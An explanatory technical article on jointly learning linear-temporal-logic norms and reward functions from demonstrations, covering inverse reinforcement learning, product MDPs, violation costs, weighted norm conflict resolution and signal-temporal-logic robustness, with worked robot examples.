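# Learning temporal-logic norms and reward functions together from demonstrations

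## Rules, rewards and learning from demonstrations

Learning norms and rewards from demonstrations is a machine learning problem in which one agent, the apprentice, watches another, the demonstrator, perform a task. The apprentice tries to work out what the demonstrator was trying to do, so that it can act the same way, even in places where it never saw the demonstrator act. It learns both norms, which are rules about behaviour over time written in temporal logic, and a reward function, which scores whatever else the demonstrator cares about, such as speed or battery use.

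A cleaning robot in an office corridor has the goal of cleaning a room and a rule not to enter until somebody has opened the door. The door swings shut by itself, but the robot is strong enough to push it open. An apprentice sees the robot stop outside a dirty room, wait while its battery runs down, and go in some time after an occupant has opened the door. The robot may be following a rule about doors, or pushing a heavy door early in the day may use more battery than waiting. Both explanations fit what the apprentice saw. If somebody installed a lighter door, a robot following the rule would still wait, while one saving battery might push the door open.

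### States, actions and rewards

The usual model for such a setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For the corridor robot, a state would record where the robot is, whether the door is open, and how much dirt and battery charge remain. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of alternating states and actions that occurred, ending in a final state.

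Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, introduced the problem of inferring temporal-logic formulas from behaviour in an MDP. One of their test cases is a simulated vacuum cleaner whose state is a pair of numbers, the remaining units of dirt and of battery. The demonstration begins at (5, 3). The robot vacuums twice, reaching (3, 1), then docks, waits until the battery is back at 3, undocks, vacuums twice more and docks again. After ten actions it is at (1, 3), with one unit of dirt left. The apprentice is given only the MDP and this sequence of states and actions.

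The MDP needs labels to connect its states with rules. An atomic proposition is a basic true-or-false statement about a state, and a labelling function lists the propositions that are true in each state. For the vacuum cleaner, *roomClean* is true when the dirt is at 0, and *batteryDead* is true when the battery is at 0.

A reward function R attaches a number to each transition. The standard assumption is that the agent tries to make the discounted sum

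R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

as large as possible. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and it makes later rewards count for less: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from some behaviour and an MDP without its reward, and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour optimal or nearly so. Ng and Russell stated the problem formally in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which also describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

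The central difficulty is that many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrated one. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal. Finally, the demonstrated behaviour may be optimal under two rewards that mean quite different things, as with the rule and the heavy door above.

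Another problem is that inferring a reward from behaviour requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's choices depend on the reward. Most IRL algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality, but people are not noisily optimal in any simple way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats this problem at length. A wrong reward is acceptable if the apprentice only has to copy the behaviour and does so well, but it is a failure, even when the copy is perfect, if the aim is to learn what the demonstrator wants. An apprentice that reports rules to people is much closer to the second case.

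### Linear temporal logic

In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), the computer scientist Amir Pnueli argued that existing notions of program correctness came down to two: invariance, meaning that a property holds throughout a run, and eventuality, meaning that one situation will in time follow another. An operating system never halts, so it has no final output to check, but one can still require that every request eventually gets an answer. According to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), Pnueli's logic was based on a single operator, "forever", and later logics added others such as "next" and "until".

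Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions, the ordinary connectives (not ¬, and ∧, or ∨, if–then →) and four temporal operators. A formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps, where each step is the set of propositions true at that moment.

| Operator | Everyday example | A trace on which it holds | A trace on which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| X p, "next" | The lamp is on at the next step | off, on, off, off, … | off, off, on, on, … |
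| G p, "always" | The library is always quiet | quiet at every step | quiet, quiet, noisy, then quiet for ever |
| F p, "eventually" | The letter arrives at some point | no, no, no, yes, … | no at every step |
| p U q, "until" | Stand still until the light is green | still, still, green, … | still, moving, green, … |

The operators can be nested. G F *roomClean* means that the room is clean infinitely often, whereas F G *roomClean* means that from some moment on it is always clean. If b is a request and g is its answer, G(b → F g) expresses Pnueli's requirement that the operating system eventually answer every request.

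*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) defines p U q ("p until q") to mean that q will eventually hold and that p holds up to then. If the corridor rule is written as ¬*inside* U *doorOpen*, it therefore fails when the door never opens, even if the robot never enters. Most people who gave such an order would not regard that robot as disobedient. The formula (¬*inside* U *doorOpen*) ∨ G ¬*inside*, known as "weak until", also allows the robot to stay outside forever. Under either formula, the rule places no limits on later visits once the door has opened for the first time, so a supervisor who wanted permission to lapse each evening would have to add that.

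Unlike the traces in the table, demonstrations are finite. Ten quiet steps are consistent with "always quiet" but cannot establish it, and ten steps without a letter do not refute "eventually a letter". Any method that learns LTL from recorded behaviour therefore has to assume something about what would have happened after the recording stopped.

### From a formula to a memory

A computer can check an LTL formula step by step with an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states that moves between them as the labels come in. The corridor rule needs three states, here called *waiting*, *released* and *broken*. The automaton starts in *waiting*. If the next label contains *doorOpen*, it moves to *released* and stays there. If the label contains *inside* but not *doorOpen*, it moves to *broken* and stays there. On any other label, it stays in *waiting*.

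Since the trace has no last state to check, Kasenberg and Scheutz use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts or rejects a run based on the states it visits infinitely often. Its acceptance condition consists of pairs of state sets, Fin and Inf. A run is accepted if, for at least one pair, it visits the states in Fin only finitely many times and visits Inf infinitely often. For the strict reading of the corridor rule, Fin is {*waiting*, *broken*} and Inf is {*released*}, so a run that waits forever is rejected. For the lenient reading, *waiting* moves from Fin to Inf, and the three states and their transitions stay the same. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton.

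The automaton also tracks progress on the formula, which a plain MDP cannot do, as *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) points out. Suppose the robot is outside the room at noon, with the door shut and dirt inside. On Monday the occupant opened the door at eleven and it has since swung shut, so the robot may go in. On Tuesday nobody has come, so it may not. The MDP state is the same on both days, and a policy that depends only on that state must treat them alike.

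The product MDP solves this problem. Its states are pairs (s, q), with s from the original MDP and q from the automaton. When the robot acts, s changes with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton updates q according to the new state's label. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) describes this as adding a dimension to the state space. Monday noon becomes (outside, shut, dirty; *released*) and Tuesday noon becomes (outside, shut, dirty; *waiting*), so a policy over pairs can go in on one day and stay outside on the other. However, a three-state automaton triples the number of states, and a second norm with a three-state automaton would triple it again.

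Kasenberg and colleagues tested a standard IRL algorithm without the extra memory. In their example, a robot looks after a sick person who signals consent to care or withdraws it, each with probability 0.1 per time step. The robot should give care exactly when the last signal was consent, but the state records a signal only at the moment it occurs. The researchers generated 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each, ran the algorithm on them, and let the resulting policy act. In each of 500 trials, the policy gave care without consent or withheld it despite consent on 30% to 70% of the time steps.

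This result was almost certain in advance, because no policy based on that state could have done the task. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that to put the person's current wish into the state, designers would have to know beforehand which parts of the history will matter for norms the robot has not learned yet, which is nearly the same as knowing the norms. Recording the entire history would avoid the guess, but then the robot would never visit the same state twice. With a candidate formula, the automaton keeps as much of the past as that formula needs. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that other mechanisms, such as a recurrent neural network, could also learn the missing memory, though nobody could read it.

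### Why learn both

If the automaton can repair the state, a reward function over the larger state is often enough for control. One reason to keep a formula as well is to carry the task over to new settings. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which an agent wants to reach a goal without touching a bad state. Action a₁ leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p, and otherwise leaves the agent in a bad state for ever. Only a₂ can achieve the task, so it is the right choice for any p below 1.

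Suppose the task is instead specified by rewards, with +1 for the goal, −r for each step in a bad state, and γ = 0.8. Counting from the first arrival, a₁ is worth 0.8 − r. Staying in a bad state forever gives −r/(1 − 0.8) = −5r, so a₂ is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr. The agent prefers a₂ when r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. At p = 0.3, the factor 1 − 5p is negative and no penalty works, because raising r lowers the value of a₂, which risks an endless stay in a bad state, more than that of a₁, which visits one only once. A reward function that works in one building can therefore fail in another with a slipperier floor. The formula ¬*bad* U *goal* needs no such adjustment. Its automaton tracks whether a bad state has occurred, and if only runs without one count as successes, a₁ never succeeds and a₂ is better at every p below 1.

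The other argument concerns people's ability to correct the system. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, object that a system trained by IRL alone contains no explicit rule that anyone could look up and change when it misbehaves. They describe a simulated shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, and a penalty of 100 for a shoplifter who gets caught. Buying nets 30. If a caught thief keeps the trinket, stealing nets more than that on average whenever the chance of getting caught is under 30%. The rule against theft has become a penalty to weigh against the gain, and nobody reading the numbers would find the rule there. An apprentice that infers norms as formulas will still learn bad ones from thieves, but the shop's owner can read the formulas and delete a bad one.

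Unlike rewards, plain LTL formulas do not capture efficiency or degrees of violation. F *roomClean* is true whether a robot cleans now or next year. A robot that lets the room get dirty for one minute and a robot that never cleans both violate G *roomClean*, and the formula does not distinguish them. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore replace the yes-or-no verdict with a violation cost, roughly the number of time steps that would have to be ignored for the formula to hold. The verdict also cannot rank policies when norms conflict. As Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) point out in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, if no policy can obey all the norms, every policy has zero probability of doing so. Rewards allow such comparisons, and Littman and colleagues consider them most suitable where one unit, such as time, money or energy, can measure all the outcomes.

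A natural division of labour is to use formulas for what people would want to state and correct, and a reward for the underlying trade-offs. The earliest work did not combine the two. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) infer only a formula, and their MDP has no reward function. They acknowledge that a reward function could have expressed the true objective in both of their test cases, and that IRL would probably have found it faster.

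Learning the two parts together raises a question that neither raises alone, which is how to divide the explanation between them. The robot that waits at the door fits a norm about doors, and it fits a reward with a high price on pushing them. Enough freedom in the reward can make any norm look unnecessary, and a long enough list of norms leaves the reward with nothing to do. The other open question is whether the logical part stays readable once the tasks stop being toys. Anyone can take in G *roomClean* in a minute. The consent rule for the caregiving robot, in full, is

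G((*consentGiven* → ((X *careGiven*) U *consentWithdrawn*)) ∧ (*consentWithdrawn* → ((¬X *careGiven*) U *consentGiven*))),

and that is for a robot with two actions and a patient with two signals.

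## Deciding what to fix in advance and what to learn

A few trajectories cannot determine both the rules and the reward, so the builder of an apprentice has to fix part of the explanation in advance and let the algorithm learn the rest. In the example of the robot waiting at the door, a builder who already knows how much charge it takes to push a door can treat any waiting that the battery does not explain as evidence of a rule. If the builder knows the rule instead, the robot's remaining choices are evidence about the battery. A builder who knows neither needs stronger assumptions about the demonstrator, such as that it never breaks a rule and wastes little effort.

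Researchers have chosen what to fix and what to learn in at least five ways. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) supply neither a rule nor a reward and learn a single formula. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), they start from a list of formulas and learn a weight for each. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, fix a task reward and learn a formula that limits how the agent may earn it. Kyriakis, Deshmukh and Bogdan (2022), in *Learning from Demonstrations under Stochastic Temporal Logic Constraints*, fix the formula and learn to imitate the demonstrator within it. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, learn both a formula and the cost function that the demonstrator keeps low while satisfying it.

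| Learned part | Work | What the builder supplies | What comes out | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One formula, no reward | Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017 | An MDP with its transition probabilities, atomic propositions, trajectories | Several candidate formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate | Nobody can state the rule, and the state space is small (77 states took about nine hours) |
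| (b) Weights | Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018 | The same, plus the list of norms | A non-negative weight for each norm, all summing to one | People agree on the rules but not on which should give way |
| (c) A formula beside a known reward | Cho and colleagues | A task reward and demonstrations | A formula, and a policy that earns the reward within it | Success is easy to score but the proper manner is hard to write down |
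| (d) A reward or policy under a known formula | Kyriakis and colleagues | An MDP, a formula with a time limit, features of states and actions, demonstrations | A policy, without an explicit reward function | The rules come from a regulator or safety engineer, and the demonstrators sometimes break them |
| (e) Formula and reward | Chou and colleagues | The system's dynamics, successful demonstrations, a limit on their wastefulness, the general form of the cost | A formula, the regions where its propositions hold, and cost weights | Nobody knows either part, and the demonstrator reliably completes the task |

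The usual form of maximum causal entropy learning fits weights on features of states, which a person could inspect. In option (d), Kyriakis and colleagues instead optimise the policy directly, because that makes the formula easier to impose, so their method yields behaviour but does not show what the demonstrator values. A builder who wants the reward can turn to earlier work, mentioned by Chou and colleagues, that learns a reward function for a demonstrator known to satisfy a given formula. Option (e) may suit a builder who wants to learn everything, but when the cost function is unknown, Chou and colleagues cannot guarantee that their search ends in finite time.

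All five options also fix a vocabulary. An apprentice without the proposition *doorOpen* cannot learn a rule about open doors, however many demonstrations it receives. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that nobody may have a list of the morally relevant propositions, but reply that IRL algorithms also depend on features somebody has chosen. Chou and colleagues relax the assumption by learning where each proposition holds, but this can cause errors. In one test, a simulated drone had to visit three regions and avoid a building, and their algorithm misidentified one of the regions as the obstacle when given a single demonstration. A second demonstration corrected the error, and labels supplied by hand would have done so too.

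### What Kasenberg and Scheutz did not learn

Neither of the two papers by Kasenberg and Scheutz learns a reward, though both discuss rewards at length. In 2018, Kasenberg and Scheutz again leave the reward out of the MDP as unnecessary. Their example is a grid of nine cells, where the agent should spend as much time as it can in the top-left cell and keep out of the cell below. Most researchers would write the first aim as a reward. Kasenberg and Scheutz write it as the norm G *goodCell*, alongside a second norm, G ¬*badCell*, and the apprentice learns only the balance between the two.

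Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that their algorithm resembles IRL. Ng and Russell's algorithm learns weights on numerical features of a state, and theirs learns weights on formulas. But the weights can only represent concerns that some formula already mentions. If the demonstrator also wants to save battery charge and no norm mentions the battery, the algorithm must either adjust the weights of the other norms to account for that preference or miss it.

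The two papers also do not combine into a method for learning several norms together with their weights. The 2017 search produces alternatives, from which a person should pick one. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018), a summary of his doctoral research, lists as future work a combination that would find a set of norms and a weight vector that jointly explain the behaviour. In a talk the following March, Kasenberg (2019) treated satisfying several LTL objectives and inferring LTL goals as two separate abilities. Other papers turned to explanation. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) lets users add and remove norms in ordinary language, and *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues) has an agent answer "why" questions about rules that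 somebody has specified. None of this work learns a weighted set of norms from demonstrations, so the 2018 plan seems not to have been carried out.

### The 2017 case for a hybrid

Kasenberg and Scheutz, with Thomas Arnold, explained why they left rewards out. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark had suggested IRL as a route to "value alignment", partly because explicit rules seemed too rigid to cover many domains. Arnold and colleagues reply that people judge an action not only by the behaviour they see but also by what the agent intended, what its reasons were, which norm applied and what else it could have done. Suppose a robot has learned by imitation to stand in a queue, and somebody asks what it is doing. It might answer that this is what it has learned standing in line to be, that it wants a ticket, or that this is how a line works. Each answer suits a different question, and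 a record of inferred preferences does not distinguish them.

Arnold and colleagues also argue that norms matter most where experience is missing. An agent should not learn by trial and error that stabbing people is wrong. An IRL apprentice avoids trial and error, but it can't control which situations the demonstrator meets, so it may face one it has never seen demonstrated. Even a record of the right action for every state, they add, would not give it the reasons for those actions.

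In their proposal, the agent has both explicit norms and a reward, and it maximises the reward only over the actions that best satisfy the norms. The norms could come from instructions in ordinary language, or from grammatical inference, which learns an automaton from runs that it should accept or reject. So the 2017 hybrid was an architecture for an agent that already has a reward and would learn its norms by a method other than IRL.

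In 2018 Kasenberg and Scheutz summarized the case against rewards in three claims: Markovian rewards cannot capture norms that depend on history, reward functions are hard to interpret, and they can be hard to transfer to new environments. The standard reply to all three is to define the reward over a larger state.

### What a larger state repairs

The claim about history rests on a small proof. Arnold and colleagues describe an MDP with a middle state and two end states. The agent can move from either end only to the middle, and from the middle to either end. Two norms together require it to leave the middle on the opposite side from where it entered. A Markovian reward always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action per state, and no such policy can satisfy both norms. Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate at 50% for any policy that depends only on the current state, including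 random ones.

The lowest possible error rate is one half. Suppose the policy goes right with probability x. It errs whenever it repeats its previous choice, which happens with probability x² + (1 − x)². This equals ½ when x = ½ and is larger otherwise. A policy that always goes right moves back and forth between the middle and the right-hand end, and is wrong on every visit to the middle after the first.

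Adding one bit to the state, to record which end the agent came from, removes the difficulty, because a reward of 1 for leaving by the other end then makes patrolling optimal. Arnold and colleagues accept this and name two ways to build such a state. "Moral splitting" adds just the morally relevant history to a state, while "moral grouping" starts from full histories and merges those that are morally alike. They object that IRL does neither by itself. As the consent example in the previous section showed, the designers would have to foresee which bit to add.

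The remaining claim is narrower than the original, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's own planner shows. The planner uses ordinary dynamic programming on the product MDP and penalizes the agent by a norm's weight at each time step when the agent suspends that norm. With the sign reversed, this penalty is a Markovian reward over a larger state. The two sides therefore agree that rewards can carry temporal norms once the state includes the necessary memory, but they disagree about where that memory should come from.

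The larger state does little to settle whether formulas are easier to read than rewards. A reward attached to "in the middle, having come from the left" is as clear as a formula, though the same reward over a neural network's memory would not be. Rewards can also be readable without any logic. In the drone test, Chou and colleagues learn a cost that trades off path length against angular acceleration, which an engineer can check at a glance. Formulas are therefore easier to read than rewards spread over thousands of states or encoded in a network, but not easier than short weighted sums of named quantities. Arnold and colleagues did not test whether people understand formulas better than rewards.

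The best support for the transfer claim was the example from Littman and colleagues, in which no single penalty for touching a bad state worked on every floor. Adding the automaton's state to the agent's state fixes the reward there as well. Suppose the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal without violating the formula, and 0 otherwise. The route through the bad state is then worth 0 and the slippery route is worth 0.8(1 − p), so the agent picks the slippery route for every p below 1. Discounting can still make the agent choose the wrong route. A certain route of ten steps is worth 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, while a one-step route that succeeds one time in five and otherwise fails for good is worth 0.16. The agent would take the one-step route, even though the ten-step route has the higher probability of satisfying the formula.

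A learned formula, like a learned reward, can depend on the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. Chou and colleagues recorded a point robot that fetches a mug, goes to a coffee machine and then to a goal, on two different floor plans. On one plan the coffee machine lay on the most efficient route to the goal, and from that demonstration alone the algorithm did not learn that the robot must visit the machine before the goal. On the other plan the robot had to double back for the coffee, which revealed the order. The rule learned from both demonstrations worked on a new plan, but only because somebody had marked the mug, the machine and the goal on each map.

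### Hard constraints and weighted norms

The builder also has to decide whether the agent may ever break a norm. Arnold and colleagues observe that some norms work like taboos, where the main thing is not to violate them, while others are aspirations, such as kindness to children, which people fulfil to varying degrees. A hard constraint suits a taboo. Their grid example has two goal squares, and a norm forbids the one that is easier to reach and may carry the higher reward. The agent goes to the other square, and increasing the forbidden square's reward would not change that.

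Soft norms can be traded off against each other, sometimes with bad results. For example, a hospital robot might have two weighted norms, to keep the ward quiet and never to give a patient somebody else's medicine. A patient will not stop shouting, and a sedative prescribed for the patient in the next bed is within reach. Violation cost counts time steps, so giving the sedative adds the medicine norm's weight once. At γ = 0.99, endless noise adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 times the weight of the quiet norm. Unless the medicine norm weighs more than 100 times as much, the robot gives the sedative. Even that margin is not enough for future violations, because a wrong dose 200 steps away counts for only about 13% of its weight today. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that how bad it is to break a real moral norm probably does not depend mainly on how long the violation lasts.

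Hard constraints fail when the agent cannot comply. Suppose the corridor robot must also go to anyone who calls for help, and someone calls from behind the closed door. Every policy now breaks a hard rule, so the rules cannot rank the policies. Norms about repair raise the same difficulty. "Do not track mud into the room, and if you do, clean it up" contains a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises only from breaking another. Once the mud is on the floor, the hard constraint is broken whether or not the robot cleans. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) identifies this gap in an earlier technique for training agents on norms, which could not tell which of two forbidden actions was the lesser breach. It closes the gap by counting violations for each action.

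Neufeld credits Kasenberg and Scheutz with handling conflicts systematically, but considers LTL not expressive enough for norms. It has no natural way to express explicit permissions, or norms under which one thing counts as another, such as opening a certain file counting as a violation of a patient's privacy. Designers whose rules depend on such definitions would have to build them into the propositions beforehand.

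A hard limit on a probability falls between the two kinds of constraint, and is useful where accidents happen whatever the agent does. Kyriakis and colleagues place an agent on a slippery five-by-five grid with a hole in one corner, and require its chance of being within one cell of the hole to be at most 10% at each time step up to the tenth. The policy they recover steers away from that corner. But the limit applies to each step separately, so the chance of coming near the hole at some point can be well above 10%.

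The choice also changes what the apprentice can learn. Chou and colleagues assume that every demonstration satisfies the true formula. If the corridor robot waits at the door on ninety-nine mornings but pushes it open on the hundredth to reach someone who has fallen, their algorithm must either reject the door rule or find a longer formula that includes an exception. An algorithm that learns weighted norms can keep the rule and treat the hundredth morning as a violation with a finite penalty. However, if the demonstrator never had a strong reason to break the rule, its behaviour is the same whether the rule is absolute or only heavily weighted, so the builder has to decide which it is.

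## Measuring how far behaviour departs from a rule

A learner that allows for exceptions needs a number for how badly a stretch of behaviour breaks a rule. In 2017, Kasenberg and Scheutz rejected a yes-or-no test because it does not distinguish one lapse from constant violation.

Checking only whether behaviour satisfies a rule causes a serious problem for learning. Suppose a cleaner keeps a room spotless for 99 steps in every hundred, and an apprentice tests G *roomClean* (the room is always clean) as an explanation. The cleaner breaks the rule, and so does a robot that wanders at random. The test therefore gives the apprentice no evidence that the rule is relevant, although it accounts for nearly all of the cleaner's behaviour.

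### Counting the steps to leave out

The violation cost of a trajectory is the smallest discounted number of time steps that must be left out for the rest to satisfy the norm. For a trajectory τ and a formula φ,

Viol_φ(τ) = min over N of Σ_{t ∈ N} γᵗ,

where N ranges over the sets of time steps whose removal from τ leaves a sequence that satisfies φ.

Suppose the rule is G ¬*badCell*, the discount factor is 0.9, and an agent is in the bad cell only at steps 1 and 2. Both steps must be removed to satisfy the rule, so the cost is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the same visit happened one step earlier, the cost would be 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The cost is 0 if the agent never enters the cell and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if it is always there.

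For a rule of the form G p, where p is a single proposition, the steps to leave out are just the steps where p is false. For a rule with a trigger, leaving out the trigger can be enough, so the violation cost can be small even when the violation is long. Suppose a patient who has consented to care withdraws consent at step 4, and the caregiving robot carries on for 50 steps until the patient consents again. If step 4 is left out, the remaining record contains no withdrawal, and the consent rule holds. The violation cost is therefore 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and it would be the same for 500 steps of unwanted care.

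The idea of penalizing skipped steps came from motion planning. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, studied an autonomous car that has to reach its destination even if it must break some rules of the road. They delete states from the car's path until the rest obeys a rule, and the penalty for each deleted state is its duration times the rule's priority. Their planner assumes deterministic actions and finite paths. Kasenberg and Scheutz extended the idea to MDPs, where outcomes are random, and to infinite trajectories.

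### Computing the cost step by step

The minimum ranges over infinitely many sets of steps, so trying them all is impossible. Kasenberg and Scheutz turn the problem into a series of choices in the product MDP. Each time the agent lands in a new state, it chooses whether the norm's automaton reads the new label ("keep") or ignores it ("suspend"). Keeping the norm moves the automaton as usual with no penalty, while suspending it leaves the automaton where it was and adds a penalty of 1. A dummy state before step 0 lets the agent suspend the norm at the first step too.

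The expected cost V(s, q) of following a policy π from state s, with the automaton in state q, comes from repeating this update until the values settle:

V(s, q) ← Σₐ π(a | s, q) Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) · min{1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, δ(q, L(s′)))}

Here L(s′) is the label of the new state, and δ(q, L(s′)) is the automaton's state after reading it. The first term in the braces is the cost of suspending and the second is the cost of keeping. The minimum is inside the sum over s′ because the agent sees the new state before choosing whether to suspend or keep. Otherwise this is a Bellman update, the standard dynamic programming step that computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it.

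With this update alone, an agent that always kept the norm would have a cost of zero. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore find the product states from which the automaton can no longer accept, whatever the agent does, and fix their cost at the maximum, 1/(1 − γ).

The automaton for G ¬*badCell* has two states, *intact* and *broken*, and nothing leads out of *broken*. At γ = 0.9 every product state containing *broken* therefore costs 10. In the example the agent's path is fixed, so the sums drop out and the cost can be computed backwards from the end:

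| Step the agent is about to reach | In the bad cell? | Cost of suspending | Cost of keeping | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or later | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 1 |
| 1 | yes | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 1.9 |
| 0 | no | 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 | 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 | 1.71 |

The update gives 1.71 again. It understates the penalty for an agent that never leaves the bad cell, because letting the automaton break at step 0 gives a penalty of only 9, while suspending the norm at every step would give 10. At γ = 0.99 the penalties are 99 and 100, so the difference hardly matters.

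Demonstrations are finite, so an apprentice also has to assign a cost to what happens after the recording stops. Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm goes through the recorded states in order and records the lowest-cost way to reach each possible automaton state. It then adds the discounted cost of acting at random forever from the last state. They admit that the demonstrator probably did not start acting at random, but assuming that it kept trying to obey the rule would make every candidate rule look better than it should. The choice of assumption matters because, at γ = 0.99, the steps after a recording of ten actions account for about 90% of the maximum possible cost.

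### Choosing between conflicting norms

Norm conflict resolution is the method that Kasenberg and Scheutz presented in 2018 for an agent that cannot obey all its norms. Each norm φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the cost of a trajectory is the weighted sum

w₁ Viol_φ₁(τ) + w₂ Viol_φ₂(τ) + … + wₙ Viol_φₙ(τ).

The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected penalty. Every norm has its own automaton, and the agent chooses separately whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending norm i for one step adds its weight wᵢ to the penalty. The update uses the action with the lowest expected penalty in each state instead of averaging over a given policy. A person sets the weights, though an apprentice can also estimate them from demonstrations.

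The planner first finds the regions of the product MDP where the agent can stay forever while every automaton accepts, and computes the lowest-cost way to act within each one. It then computes the lowest-cost way to reach a region from every other state. States that cannot reach any region keep the maximum cost, which is the sum of the weights divided by 1 − γ.

An agent that minimises its measured violation may put a duty off forever. Under a norm such as G F *docked*, which requires the robot to dock again and again, staying away for one more step adds no violation. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore have the agent occasionally take a random action within the region, so that it eventually visits every state there. In their test domains, a stricter limit on the allowed actions was enough. The planner mainly outputs a set of allowed actions for each state, so a second algorithm could maximise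 a reward over those actions, as in the 2017 hybrid.

The planner was tested on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, with γ = 0.99. A simulated person moves between the rooms with probability 0.125 at each step and, in three of the four scenarios, makes a new mess with probability 0.2. The norms have weights of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting somebody who is talking, 200 for not getting damaged, and 40,000 for not letting a person get injured.

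| Scenario | Costs of the main options | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cleaning, with new messes | The robot can stop to recharge now and then, or run out of battery and never clean again | Cleaned for as long as it could, then docked |
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Wait: 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97; vacuum: at least 200 | Waited, and cleaned any new mess in the other room |
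| Broken glass, with no way to warn the person | Leave it for one step: at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001; vacuum: 200 | Vacuumed up the glass |
| Broken glass, with the person on the phone in the other room | Warn the person and leave the glass: 103.96; vacuum: 200 | Interrupted the call |

In the last scenario, the person is still on the phone with probability 0.8 when the robot arrives one step later, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The other 100 comes from the floor staying dirty forever, since the robot never goes back for the glass.

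This decision depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.995, the penalty for a floor that stays dirty forever is 200 instead of 100, which brings the total penalty for warning the person to about 204. The penalty for vacuuming is still 200, so the robot would vacuum up the glass and accept the damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights themselves and describe the test as a proof of concept. Their scenarios show that the planner acts as its weights imply, but they did not test whether people would agree with its decisions.

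### Robustness

Many robots deal with distances, speeds and forces, and can break rules about them by a little or a lot. Signal temporal logic (STL) is similar to LTL but handles such quantities. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the distance to the nearest person is at least 1 metre", and its temporal operators can have time limits. Violation in STL is measured by robustness, which *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) describes as the margin by which a formula is satisfied.

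The robustness of a formula is computed from the robustness of its parts. For "distance ≥ 1", the robustness at a given moment is the distance minus 1. "Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

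Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1 metre away from people. The table gives the distance in metres over six steps for two ways of breaking the rule. After that, the robot stays 2 metres away in both cases.

| Behaviour | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Violation cost (γ = 0.9) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers just inside the limit | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.10 | −0.1 |
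| Darts in once | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.81 | −0.8 |

Hovering is almost four times as bad as darting in when measured by violation cost, but darting in is eight times as bad as hovering when measured by robustness. The measures disagree because violation cost doesn't depend on how far the robot goes past the limit, and robustness doesn't depend on how long it stays there. The dart would still have a violation cost of 0.81 if the robot had come no closer than 0.99 metres, and the hovering would still have a robustness of −0.1 if it had lasted for an hour.

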